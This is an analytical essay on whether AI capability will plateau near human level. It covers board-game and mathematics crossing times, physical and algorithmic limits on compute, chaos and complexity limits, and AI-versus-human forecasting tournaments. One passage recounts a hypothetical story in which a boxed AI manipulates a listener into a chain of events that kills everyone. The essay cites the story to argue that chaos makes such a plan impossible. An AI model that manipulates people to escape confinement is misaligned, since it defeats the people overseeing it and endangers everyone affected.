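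The estimates for the other board games have similar weaknesses. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early programs, which seldom entered tournaments. Its end point is firmer, because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and by October a newer version was beating that AlphaGo in 89 games out of 100. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) uses as its end point a 1994 match between the program Chinook and the world champion, Marion Tinsley, whom Chinook never beat. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because of cancer. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) uses a high professional standard, which is lower than beating every human player.

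The apparent exception of picture recognition rests on weak human scores. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median score of 81%, or 19% errors, for five people who had no time limit and five guesses per picture. A program passed that in 2012 with 15.3% errors. The best human score came from a volunteer in another study who had learned many of the categories and made 5.1% errors, and a program beat that in 2015 with about 4.5%. Nobody trains from childhood to sort pictures into a thousand categories, so the top of the human range might be well above that volunteer's score.

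Training matters in the games too. A reader of Grace's *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015) pointed out that a chess champion differs from a beginner in both intelligence and practice. If everyone had practised equally, the range would be narrower and machines would have crossed it sooner. The top of the range also moves. The writer Henrik Karlsson describes how human Go players improved after the release of Leela Zero, an open-source program that let them see how a strong AI chose its moves.

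Even with generous allowances for these faults, the board games do not fit the idea that machines would cross the human range in a single day. Alexander tries several ways to reconcile them with the similarity of human brains. In one, he imagines a girl whose parents have locked her computer so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it does a few sums a second on a machine that could do billions. A beginner at chess may be using the brain in the same roundabout way, while a master has learned to use much more of its power. Small differences between brains could then produce enormous differences in performance on tasks the brain did not evolve to do.

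If so, the range should be narrower on tasks that people evolved to do, such as seeing. Picture-recognition systems crossed the human range quickly, which weakly supports this. Alexander doubted the explanation because driving draws on vision and coordination, yet the self-driving cars of 2017 seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

He also considers that Yudkowsky's diagram may be wrong, and that Einstein is as far above an average person as the average person is above a mouse. Machines would then take a long time to cross the human range. But evolution would have made an enormous leap from apes to people in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. If the human range is wide, machines could therefore take a long time to reach Einstein's level and still have a great deal of room to improve beyond it.

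### Three years in mathematics

The newest crossing of the human range, in mathematics, was much faster than those in the board games. Mukunda (2026), in the Bloomberg article *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, reports that three years after OpenAI described its models as good at primary-school mathematics, they solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In between, in 2024, OpenAI's model o1 performed as well as the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying test for the country's Mathematical Olympiad.

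Both ends of this range are less exact than a chess rating. By the rule that AI Impacts applied to Deep Blue, solving one problem that nobody had been able to solve would not show that a system is better than the best mathematicians at all of mathematics, which includes deciding what is worth proving. The starting date depends on which machines count. The Logic Theorist program was proving textbook theorems in 1956, and counting from then gives 70 years. The three-year figure covers only general-purpose language models, which learned mathematics along with many other subjects.

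How long machines take to cross the human range depends on how fast they are improving as well as on how wide the range is. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it doubled about 33 times in the 49 years that machines took to cross the range in chess. An earlier study by Grace found that better algorithms had contributed between 50% and 100% as much as better hardware in six fields, including chess. Chess therefore took very roughly 50 to 65 doublings of effective compute. If effective compute now grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it doubled about ten times in the three years that mathematics took. Mathematics therefore took about a sixteenth as many years as chess but between a fifth and a seventh as many doublings, so much of its apparent speed came from faster growth in effective compute.

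In 2015, Grace suggested why general AI might need fewer doublings than chess programs did. Chess programs of the time gained 30 to 60 rating points each time their hardware doubled. From correlations between brain size and intelligence, which she considered problematic but suggestive, she calculated very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points. At that rate, about seven doublings would cover the 2,000 points between a beginner and a world champion. The record in mathematics is consistent with modern systems scaling more like brains than like old chess programs. However, the estimate of ten doublings leaves out the extra computation that newer systems use while answering each problem.

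Some other fields will probably take longer than three years. Mukunda points out that mathematics, programming and weather forecasting all offer plenty of training data, quick feedback, and answers that are clearly right or wrong. But cancer research depends on experiments in living bodies that can take years to give a result, so an AI system has far fewer chances to correct itself.

A crossing time does not measure how far the ceiling lies above the best human performance, and that distance differs greatly between board games. Thirteen years after Chinook's match with Tinsley, researchers worked out how either side can always force a draw at draughts, so no program can do better than a draw against a perfect opponent. Chess programs have kept improving since 2006, with no sign of a limit. By 2024 the best had a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882. That gap implies an expected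 score of 98.8% against a human at the record rating.

### Why the human level is an unlikely stopping place

Progress in chess did not noticeably slow at the human record, and the biology of the brain suggests why other abilities need not stop there either. Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us* describes the human level as an accident of evolution. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the body has limited energy to spare for the brain, and nerve cells are slow. A machine can be the size of a building, and its signals travel millions of times faster than a nerve's. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, adds that a laboratory can hire more researchers but not one with three times the usual brain volume. AI developers, however, can build larger systems.

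Yudkowsky also thinks people are badly adapted to science. The human brain evolved for hunting and for arguing over food, and people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. He compares Einstein's achievement to building the fastest car ever made out of jelly. If he is right, there should be plenty of room to do scientific research better than even the best scientists do.

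These facts show that human beings are not at the limit of what is possible, but not that they are far from it on any particular task. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* uses studies of human experts to examine how far from the limit people are. Novices reason laboriously through the options and often still choose badly, while experts have built up detailed mental models of the subject and usually recognise at once what to do. In one case Sotala describes, a fire lieutenant ordered a crew out of a house because the kitchen fire was too hot, too quiet and hardly affected by water. The floor collapsed moments later, because the main fire was in a basement the lieutenant did not know existed.

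People acquire such models only through practice with good feedback. Sotala reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions, in which chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists perform badly. In some fields where experts perform badly, experienced practitioners are hardly better than beginners, so the human range is narrow and a machine that crossed it would not have achieved much. Whether it could go much further depends on why the experts do badly. If the outcomes are unpredictable, machines will do badly too. But if the outcomes are predictable and practitioners never learn how their cases turned out, a system trained on millions of complete records could do far better than any of them.

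Sotala argues that machines could surpass human experts even with models similar to theirs. AI systems can learn from more data, notice patterns that people have missed, and follow several lines of research at once without losing track of the main question. Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits, but sees no reason to think people are already close to them.

Google DeepMind plans for AI to keep improving at a task after it matches the most capable person, an assumption that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls "no human ceiling." People could not keep up with such systems, so the company expects AI eventually to do most of the intellectual work of AI safety.

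The paper points to tasks on which machines already outperform every human, including chess, Go, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and predicting the shapes of proteins. These prove that the human level is not a universal barrier, but each comes from a specialised system. The paper argues that AI is becoming more general, so superhuman performance should spread to more tasks. In 2025 this was a projection, as general systems were still well below experts on many tasks. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 have made it much more convincing. The paper also reports an unsuccessful search for a principled argument that progress would stop at the human level. It calls this evidence "somewhat anecdotal" and accepts that such an argument may exist.

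### Could human data hold machines back?

The best candidate for such an argument starts from the fact that language models learn by predicting human writing. A model that perfectly predicts what a mediocre doctor would write will give mediocre medical advice, and no document records how a mind better than any human would have run a hospital. On this view, AI progresses quickly while it has people to learn from and slows down once it catches up with the best of them. That would produce a result much like Ruth's forecast, even though nothing in physics or biology makes the human level special.

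Go is a clear counterexample. The first version of AlphaGo learned from records of human games and still went on to beat the best human players. A later version learned only by playing against itself, and won 89 out of 100 games against the version before it. This works because the rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can discover better moves without human examples. Mathematics is similar, since a computer can check a formal proof that no person knew how to write. Predicting human text can also require more than human ability. If a text gives the product of two enormous primes and then the primes themselves, a perfect predictor would have to factorise the product.

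The argument is stronger where people are the only judges. To train a system to write business strategies, a developer has to reward the good ones, but a strategy may take years to succeed or fail. If human reviewers choose the winners instead, they may reject a brilliant plan because they do not understand it. The DeepMind paper describes this as a central problem for safety. It proposes using AI to help people judge the work of systems more capable than themselves, and predicts that such judgements will be expensive.

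Even so, people can often recognise better work than they can produce. Many readers can tell which of two novels is better without being able to write either. Training on human judgement could therefore take machines past the best human work, until reviewers can no longer tell which of two pieces is better. For tasks judged this way, Ruth's expectation that machines will stop slightly above the best experts is quite plausible, unless what they learn on checkable tasks carries over to these.

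In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan, who is sceptical about fast progress, accepts that significant generalisation from games to more open-ended tasks would count against his view that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. So would truly convincing simulations, in which a system could practise without waiting for real results. Research mathematics is more open-ended than Go, because nobody tells the mathematician which intermediate results to look for. But a computer can still check the finished proof, so the results of 2026 only partly meet his test.

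## Limits set by physics, hardware and algorithms

If human data doesn't keep machines near the human level, some higher limit must stop them. The laws of physics limit every computer, but most of these limits are too remote to help forecasters much, so the practical debate is about nearer limits in chips, energy and algorithms.

### Bounds on any computer

| Bound | What it limits | Value |
|---|---|---|
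| Landauer's limit | Energy needed to erase one bit | About 3×10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
| Bremermann's limit | Bits processed per second in a given mass | About 1.4×10⁵⁰ per kilogram |
| Bekenstein's bound | Bits stored in a sphere of a given mass and radius | About 2.6×10⁴³ per kilogram per metre of radius |
| Speed of light | How soon one part of a machine can affect another | About 300,000 km per second |

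Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before, which turns two possible states into one. That lowers the entropy of the device, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. The device must therefore give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. In 2012 Bérut and colleagues erased a bit stored in the position of a tiny bead held by a laser. The more slowly they erased it, the closer the heat came to Landauer's minimum.

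Ordinary logic erases bits constantly. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, and could in principle go below Landauer's limit. But it would need extra memory and have to run slowly to save much energy.

Bremermann's limit comes from quantum mechanics, which restricts how quickly a system with a given amount of energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd used a later version of this idea to describe the fastest possible computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. It could perform about 5×10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits. To reach that speed, it would have to turn all its mass into energy and become a ball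 of radiation at more than 500 million degrees.

Bekenstein's bound on information storage is also very high. A sphere with the size and mass of a human brain could hold at most about 10⁴² bits. The brain itself probably stores around 10¹⁵, if each of its roughly 10¹⁴ synapses holds a few bits.

The speed of light is the only one of the four limits that large machines already come up against. In Lloyd's computer, each bit could change about ten billion times while light crossed its one-litre volume, so the parts would have to work almost independently. The same problem affects larger and slower machines. A fast nerve signal crosses a human brain in about 1.5 milliseconds. Light travels 450 km in that time, so a signal could cross a machine 450 km wide as quickly as one crosses a brain. In a computer the size of Jupiter, which Yudkowsky placed far above Einstein on a scale of intelligence,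 a signal would take nearly half a second to cross. Such a machine could do a great deal of thinking in parallel, but it could not have one quick train of thought that used the whole machine.

The speed of a training run is limited because each step has to finish before the next can begin, however many chips share the work. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls this limit a "latency wall".

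Landauer's limit applies long before Bremermann's. A machine with the mass of a brain and a brain's power supply of 20 watts could erase at most 7×10²¹ bits a second. Bremermann's limit for the same mass is about 28 orders of magnitude higher. Computation per joule is the useful measure for any computer that has to get rid of its heat.

### What a joule buys

Engineers count the work of AI chips in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The comparison below uses Forethought's 2025 figures for chips and the Landauer limit, and assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts.

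| Machine | Operations per joule | Distance below the Landauer machine |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip | About 10¹³ | 6.5 orders of magnitude |
| Human brain | About 5×10¹³ | 5.8 orders of magnitude |
| Machine near the Landauer limit | About 3×10¹⁹ | – |

The brain's figure is the least certain, because nobody knows how many chip operations it takes to do the work of a synapse. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Joseph Carlsmith treated 10¹⁵ operations a second as probably enough to match the brain, but his main method gave a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Today's chips are about 20 times as efficient as the brain at the low end of that range and about 500 times less efficient at the high end. Genewein and colleagues also point out that analogue computation, which the brain partly uses, might in principle need less energy than digital.

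The ceiling for the Landauer machine also depends on an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Forethought assumes ten. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in sixteen bits and returns eight, so it erases at least eight, and Forethought adds two for intermediate steps. But an ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers contains several hundred logic gates. If each gate erases one bit, the ceiling falls by about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

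The need for reliability lowers the limit further. Heat can flip bits at random, and keeping the rate of such errors below one in 10¹⁷ takes an energy barrier nearly 60 times Landauer's minimum. Current circuit designs lose this barrier energy every time they switch. Together, the two corrections would cut the room for improvement over today's chips from 6.5 orders of magnitude to a little over three.

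Cooling the machine does not save energy on Earth. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is a hundred times lower at 3 degrees above absolute zero than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use up all the energy saved.

### Forethought's estimate of the room above today's AI

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) is the most explicit attempt to measure all the limits on one scale. Forethought, a group that researches the transition to advanced AI, calls the paper "a rough research note" and is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The note does not consider whether regulation, diminishing returns or anything else might stop progress before it reaches those limits.

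The scale used here is effective compute, which can grow if AI chips get more energy, if they do more operations per joule, or if better software gets more out of each operation. These gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add.

| Source of growth | Estimated room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | About 12 (from a range of 9 to 15) |
| Chip technology | About 6 |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | About 5 |
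| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | About 9 more |

The estimate for software starts from human learning. A person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up and learning, or roughly 10¹⁵ a second for 30 years. Forethought expected a future GPT-6 to need 10²⁹ operations to train, assuming it would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2. If an operation is equally useful in both, the brain learns with 100,000 times less computation, so software could become at least five orders of magnitude more efficient.

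Forethought then adds 4 to 10 more for improvements on the brain, a range taken from Davidson and Houlden (2025). By the standards of AI training, a brain gets far too little data for its size. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and their study material could be much better. Biology also constrains the brain's algorithms, and evolution found them by blind search. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

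For chip technology, Forethought uses an Epoch AI estimate that the current way of making chips can become about 200 times more efficient, a little over two orders of magnitude. The remaining four orders of magnitude would come from unknown technology that approached the Landauer limit. Reversible computing could raise the figure further.

The estimate for chip production begins with electricity. Data centres use 1 to 1.5% of the world's supply, and AI accounts for 10 to 20% of that, so AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3%. Their share could perhaps grow a hundredfold. Forethought also assumes that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000 times, which would bring the total increase in energy for AI chips to a factor of 300,000. Collecting all the Sun's output in space would multiply the energy available by a further billion.

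The 3,000 figure is a physical limit, not something anyone plans to build. It amounts to about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Covering all land on Earth with panels of today's efficiency would supply roughly a tenth of that, which takes one order of magnitude off the total. If collectors and their computers circled the Sun at the Earth's distance, a signal traveling at the speed of light would need nearly 17 minutes to cross the system. The last nine orders of magnitude could therefore support a vast number of minds, but not one fast mind spanning the whole system.

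*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds up these figures according to how much of the work AI takes over. If AI improves only software, effective compute could rise by about 12 orders of magnitude. If it also designs better chips, the total is about 18. If machines build the chips too, the total is about 23 using energy from Earth and 32 using all the energy of the Sun. The paper calls these numbers "very rough". Its summary gives 13 for software instead of 12, but this difference is small compared with the range of 9 to 15.

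### How much can software improve?

Anyone can check the Sun's output. The software figure, which is the largest of the three on Earth, rests on much weaker evidence.

One weakness of this estimate is that we don't know how many operations a second the brain performs. If it performs 10¹⁷, a person's learning takes 10²⁶ operations, and the gap to Forethought's GPT-6 shrinks from five orders of magnitude to three. If it performs 10¹³, the gap grows to seven. Including this uncertainty widens the range for software from 9–15 orders of magnitude to 7–17.

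The starting point matters as much. Davidson and colleagues measure improvement from the first AI as capable as top human experts, and assume that training it takes 10²⁹ operations. If developers reach that level with 10²⁷ operations, they will already have made two orders of magnitude of the improvement, so less will remain.

The largest source of doubt is how much more efficient than the brain learning could become. Davidson asked various people what might produce such gains and how large each gain might be. The highest guesses add up to 14 orders of magnitude, but Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range to 10, partly because some guesses might count the same improvement twice. These are educated guesses about technology that nobody has designed. Forethought also cites the variation between people as a sign that brains could be much better. Grace's argument about broken copies weakens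 that evidence, because people may differ mainly in how much damage their brains carry.

Other researchers have used very different figures:

- *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* implies that there is hardly any room. The essay argues that programmers such as John Carmack, who wrote the software for famous video games, quickly got nearly everything possible out of each new generation of hardware.
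- *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes a forecaster who gave a 65% chance that software improvements alone would set off accelerating progress. The forecaster's best guess was that this would last for two or three orders of magnitude.
- Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* caps the efficiency of algorithms at a multiple of its 2023 level, and growth slows to nothing as it approaches the cap. The default range for the cap comes from an internal poll.

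The argument from video games does not fit the record in AI. Genewein and colleagues report that the number of operations needed to match AlexNet, a picture-recognition system from 2012, has since fallen by about two-thirds a year. Faster chips do not change this number, so the drop came from better software, and the software of 2012 was far from the best possible.

The estimate of two or three orders of magnitude conflicts with Forethought's less than it appears to. It is an estimate of how much software would improve before progress stopped accelerating, while Forethought estimates how far away the limit is. Software could have room to improve by 12 orders of magnitude, and progress could still stop accelerating after three because each improvement took more research than the last.

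The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets its ceiling on ability, with AI progress finally levelling off at the "limits of intelligence". These limits apply to abilities such as research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments. In most runs they hardly affect how long AI takes to reach superintelligence, which the model defines as exceeding the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional. That bar is far lower than Genewein and colleagues', so a system could pass it with a small part of Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude. Converting a ceiling on taste into orders of magnitude requires deciding how much taste each order of magnitude adds. Most of the difference between forecasts comes from this conversion and from guesses about improving on the brain.

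Past progress is a poor guide to the size of the remaining gains. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* finds that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls severalfold each year, perhaps tenfold or more. But relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can change an estimate nearly tenfold. A reduction of 12 orders of magnitude would take 25 years at threefold a year and 12 years at tenfold.

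These measurements also track how much computation it takes to reach a level of ability that earlier systems had already reached. Reducing that amount may be easier than getting new abilities from the same amount of computation, and Forethought's estimate depends on large gains of the second kind.

Epoch AI thinks better data could explain most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. If so, how far software can improve depends partly on where good data will come from. In its study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI estimated that the available text, images, audio and video would support training runs of between 6×10²⁸ and 2×10³² operations. AI-generated data could raise that range substantially.

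Software may also be unable to improve much without more hardware, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as driven by spending on compute, so growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete is proportional to growth in compute. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, the paper finds that AI could reach one milestone, completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability, seven years late. By contrast, in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, AI can keep improving without any increase in training compute.

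The two views are hard to tell apart from the historical record, because compute and task length both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, as they would have whether compute drove all of the progress or only part of it. The paper describes its additional experimental evidence as limited. A period when the supply of chips stalled but research continued would distinguish the two views.

### From effective compute to ability

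If Forethought is right that software can raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude, the resulting system would be as capable as one trained with today's methods on a trillion times as much hardware. Nobody has trained a system on that much hardware, so we don't know what it could do.

Effective compute cannot be defined without some other measure of ability. To claim that a new method is ten times as efficient, a researcher has to show that it reaches the same level of ability with a tenth of the computation, which requires a way to test ability. The AI Futures Project raises this problem in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and adds that treating training compute as one number that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught".

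Scaling laws are the best evidence on the conversion. They are formulas, fitted to many training runs, for how a model's predictions improve with more computation. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind produced one of the best known in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their formula describes a model's shortfall, the part of its loss above the unavoidable floor. If developers divide their computation well between a larger model and more data, then approximately:

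shortfall ∝ C^(−0.15)

where C is the training compute. Ten times the compute leaves about 70% of the shortfall, and a thousand times leaves about 35%. If the formula held over 12 orders of magnitude, which is far beyond any experiment, about 1.6% would remain.

Each tenfold increase reduces loss by a smaller absolute amount than the one before. But when loss is near its floor, a tiny fall can go with a large gain in ability, so returns may not diminish as steeply as the loss figures suggest. Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range and note that simple ones sometimes break down.

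The same growth looks different on other scales. The AI Futures Project uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and models each order of magnitude of effective compute as adding the same number of points. At the time of the update, the leading system scored 161 and the index was rising by 15 points a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, each order of magnitude adds about 15 points.

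The update also finds that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. So as effective compute rose exponentially, the index rose linearly and revenue rose exponentially. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, so it isn't a purer measure of intelligence than the index. Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude would raise AI's score on the index from 161 to about 341, and nobody knows what a system with that score could do.

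Davidson and colleagues convert the figures into a more familiar unit, the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each of these jumps took about three orders of magnitude more effective compute. Better software could therefore provide about four more such jumps, better chip technology two, and more chip production two to five. The conversion assumes that the recent relationship between effective compute and capability continues. It also doesn't measure how useful each jump would be, since the one that makes a system a reliable doctor may matter far more than an equally large one before or after it.

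Another unit could be the share of human work that AI can do. Open Philanthropy guessed in a 2023 report that going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them would take four orders of magnitude. Software would have room for three steps of that size. But the scale ends at 100%, so it cannot describe what further steps would add.

Developers also choose how to use the extra compute. They can train a larger model, let a model work longer on each problem, or run more copies. Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude cover only gains in training, not gains in running a finished model. Genewein and colleagues calculate that after ten more years of tenfold annual growth, developers could run more copies of a system than there are people on Earth for every copy they can run today. Running more copies could use up those ten orders of magnitude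 without making any one of Ruth's machines more intelligent.

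## Tasks that limit even a perfect reasoner

A task can leave little room to outperform people because people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because nobody can do it well. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives pinball as an example of the second kind. Once the ball has bounced more than a few times between the bumpers, no player, however clever, can plan the next shot, so people already play about as well as anyone could.

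Few people claim that science or politics is as easy as noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly. So if Ruth is right that machines will stop improving once they are slightly better than the best experts, many important tasks must be more like pinball, where unpredictability limits even a perfect reasoner.

### How chaos limits prediction

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could calculate the whole future. But real measurements always contain some error, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially.

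Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simplified case. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, set 5 cm apart. Suppose the ball is slightly to one side of where the player thinks it is. It will hit the curved edge of a disk at a slightly different point and leave at a slightly different angle. By the time it reaches the next disk, the error has grown by a factor of at least

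2L/R = (2 × 5)/2 = 5

where L is the gap between disks and R is their radius. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the next disk in the middle might miss it completely.

Raye's *Universal Limits on Intelligence* gives the general rule that the time over which anyone can predict a chaotic system grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. In Heninger's game, measuring 1,000 times more precisely extends the prediction by about four bounces (log 1,000 ÷ log 5). A camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre allows predictions for about three bounces. Making the camera a million times more precise, to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine more bounces.

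Heninger considers 12 bounces the limit for any intelligence, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This overstates the quantum limit. For an 80-gram steel ball, the uncertainty principle would allow a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, although heat makes the atoms in the ball and disks move by much more than that. But the correction hardly affects the conclusion, because ten million times more precision would add only ten bounces.

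The same mathematics applies to the weather. AI Impacts says that forecasts for a particular day are useless more than about ten days ahead, when historical averages do better. The averages remain predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January.

How soon chaos matters depends on how fast errors grow. The slow flow of rock inside the Earth may be chaotic, but AI Impacts doubts that errors there grow noticeably in less than 100,000 years. In networks of neurons, they can grow in less than a second. Where a person's brain is behaving chaotically, even a perfect simulation would soon behave differently from the original. But AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and easily predictable behaviour at every scale from molecules to societies.

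This rules out some stories about superintelligence. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet, which starts a long chain of events that ends with tiny factories killing everyone. No planner could foresee such a chain. A more intelligent machine would face the same fivefold growth in error at every bounce. The AI Futures Project expects self-improvement to overturn most calculations of what AI cannot do, which may be true of limits that come from today's methods, but not of this one.

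### Hard computations and missing facts

Some problems are hard even when all the facts are known. Checking that a delivery route visits 50 towns in under 2,000 km is easy, but finding such a route may require a very long search. Computer scientists use the name NP for problems whose solutions are easy to check, and P for those that are also easy to solve. "Easy" here means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026.

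Raye points out that if they do differ, they differ for every possible reasoner. Each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations that a brute-force search has to try. The 12 orders of magnitude of software improvement that Forethought estimates would therefore let such a search handle only about 40 more choices.

These limits often matter much less in practice than they seem to. They apply to the hardest cases of a problem, and real cases usually have some structure that a good algorithm can use. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one existed. Finding a route that is a few percent too long is far easier. Chess programs cannot calculate perfect play, but they beat the best human players.

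Proteins are another example. Finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain of amino acids is extremely hard in standard simplified models. But natural selection has favoured proteins that fold reliably, and AI systems predict most of their shapes well. The limits matter more in cryptography, because cryptographers try to design problems with no structure for an attacker to use, though nobody has proved that they succeed.

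Exactly where these limits lie is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the time needed to solve some NP problems grows exponentially with their size. If the hypothesis is false, P and NP could still differ, but it would be feasible to solve larger problems than most researchers had assumed.

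Logic sets another kind of limit. Turing showed that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, and Rice's theorem extends this result to almost every question about what a program does. But engineers can write particular programs in a way that lets them prove how they will behave, as they did in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system. Raye therefore goes too far in concluding that a superintelligence could predict another only by simulating it, which would take at least as much computation as running the original. Designers who wanted AI systems to be able to check one another could try to build them the same way seL4 was built.

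Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems are also less restrictive than they sound. Any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable, including a statement of its own consistency. Raye argues from related results that an AI rewriting itself could never fully verify that its successor kept what mattered. If so, self-improvement would involve some risk, but people also accept risk when they board an aircraft whose safety nobody has proved. The theorems apply to human mathematicians too, so they are no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level.

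A more ordinary limit is missing facts. Most past events left no trace, and no amount of reasoning can recover them. Existing records may also not show what caused what. Suppose patients who take a certain drug die more often than those who don't. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may give it to the sickest patients. If nobody recorded how sick the patients were, a superintelligence could not tell which was true without a trial, and trials take time. Raye still thinks better use of existing information could produce an enormous amount of new knowledge.

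### Have machines reached the ceiling in forecasting?

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people already perform close to the limit at two important tasks, and that much of the error in these tasks comes from randomness nobody can remove. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams and have simple software tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

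The forecasting website Metaculus has run the most careful test of the prediction about forecasting. In its FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of ten AI bots. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the design used in early 2026. The professionals answered 99 questions on subjects such as politics, business and health, and had three days to discuss and answer each one. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on a separate set of 198 questions, to avoid picking bots that had merely been lucky on the 99. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of each three-day period and could not see the professionals' answers.

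For each question, Metaculus divides the probability the bot team gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. A negative score means the professionals did better. The last column below shows what each average score would mean on a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave the correct answer a probability of 70%.

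| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the human professionals' lead of 0.26 points was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, professionals still took the first four places, but bots took four of the top ten, up from one in the spring.

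Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes led the summer contest with 661 points, ahead of the best human with 621. AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second, the first time AI had won. But the Cup has only about fifty questions a season, so luck matters a good deal, and with many bots entering, one is likely to be lucky.

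The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. On its scale, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and always right scores 100 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and an ordinary person 62.8.

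This comparison is weaker than Metaculus's because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the statistical adjustment for these differences becomes less reliable with time. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, adds that some questions include the current price from a prediction market. None of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, clearly beat that price. Equal scores on those questions may partly reflect both people and machines relying on the market.

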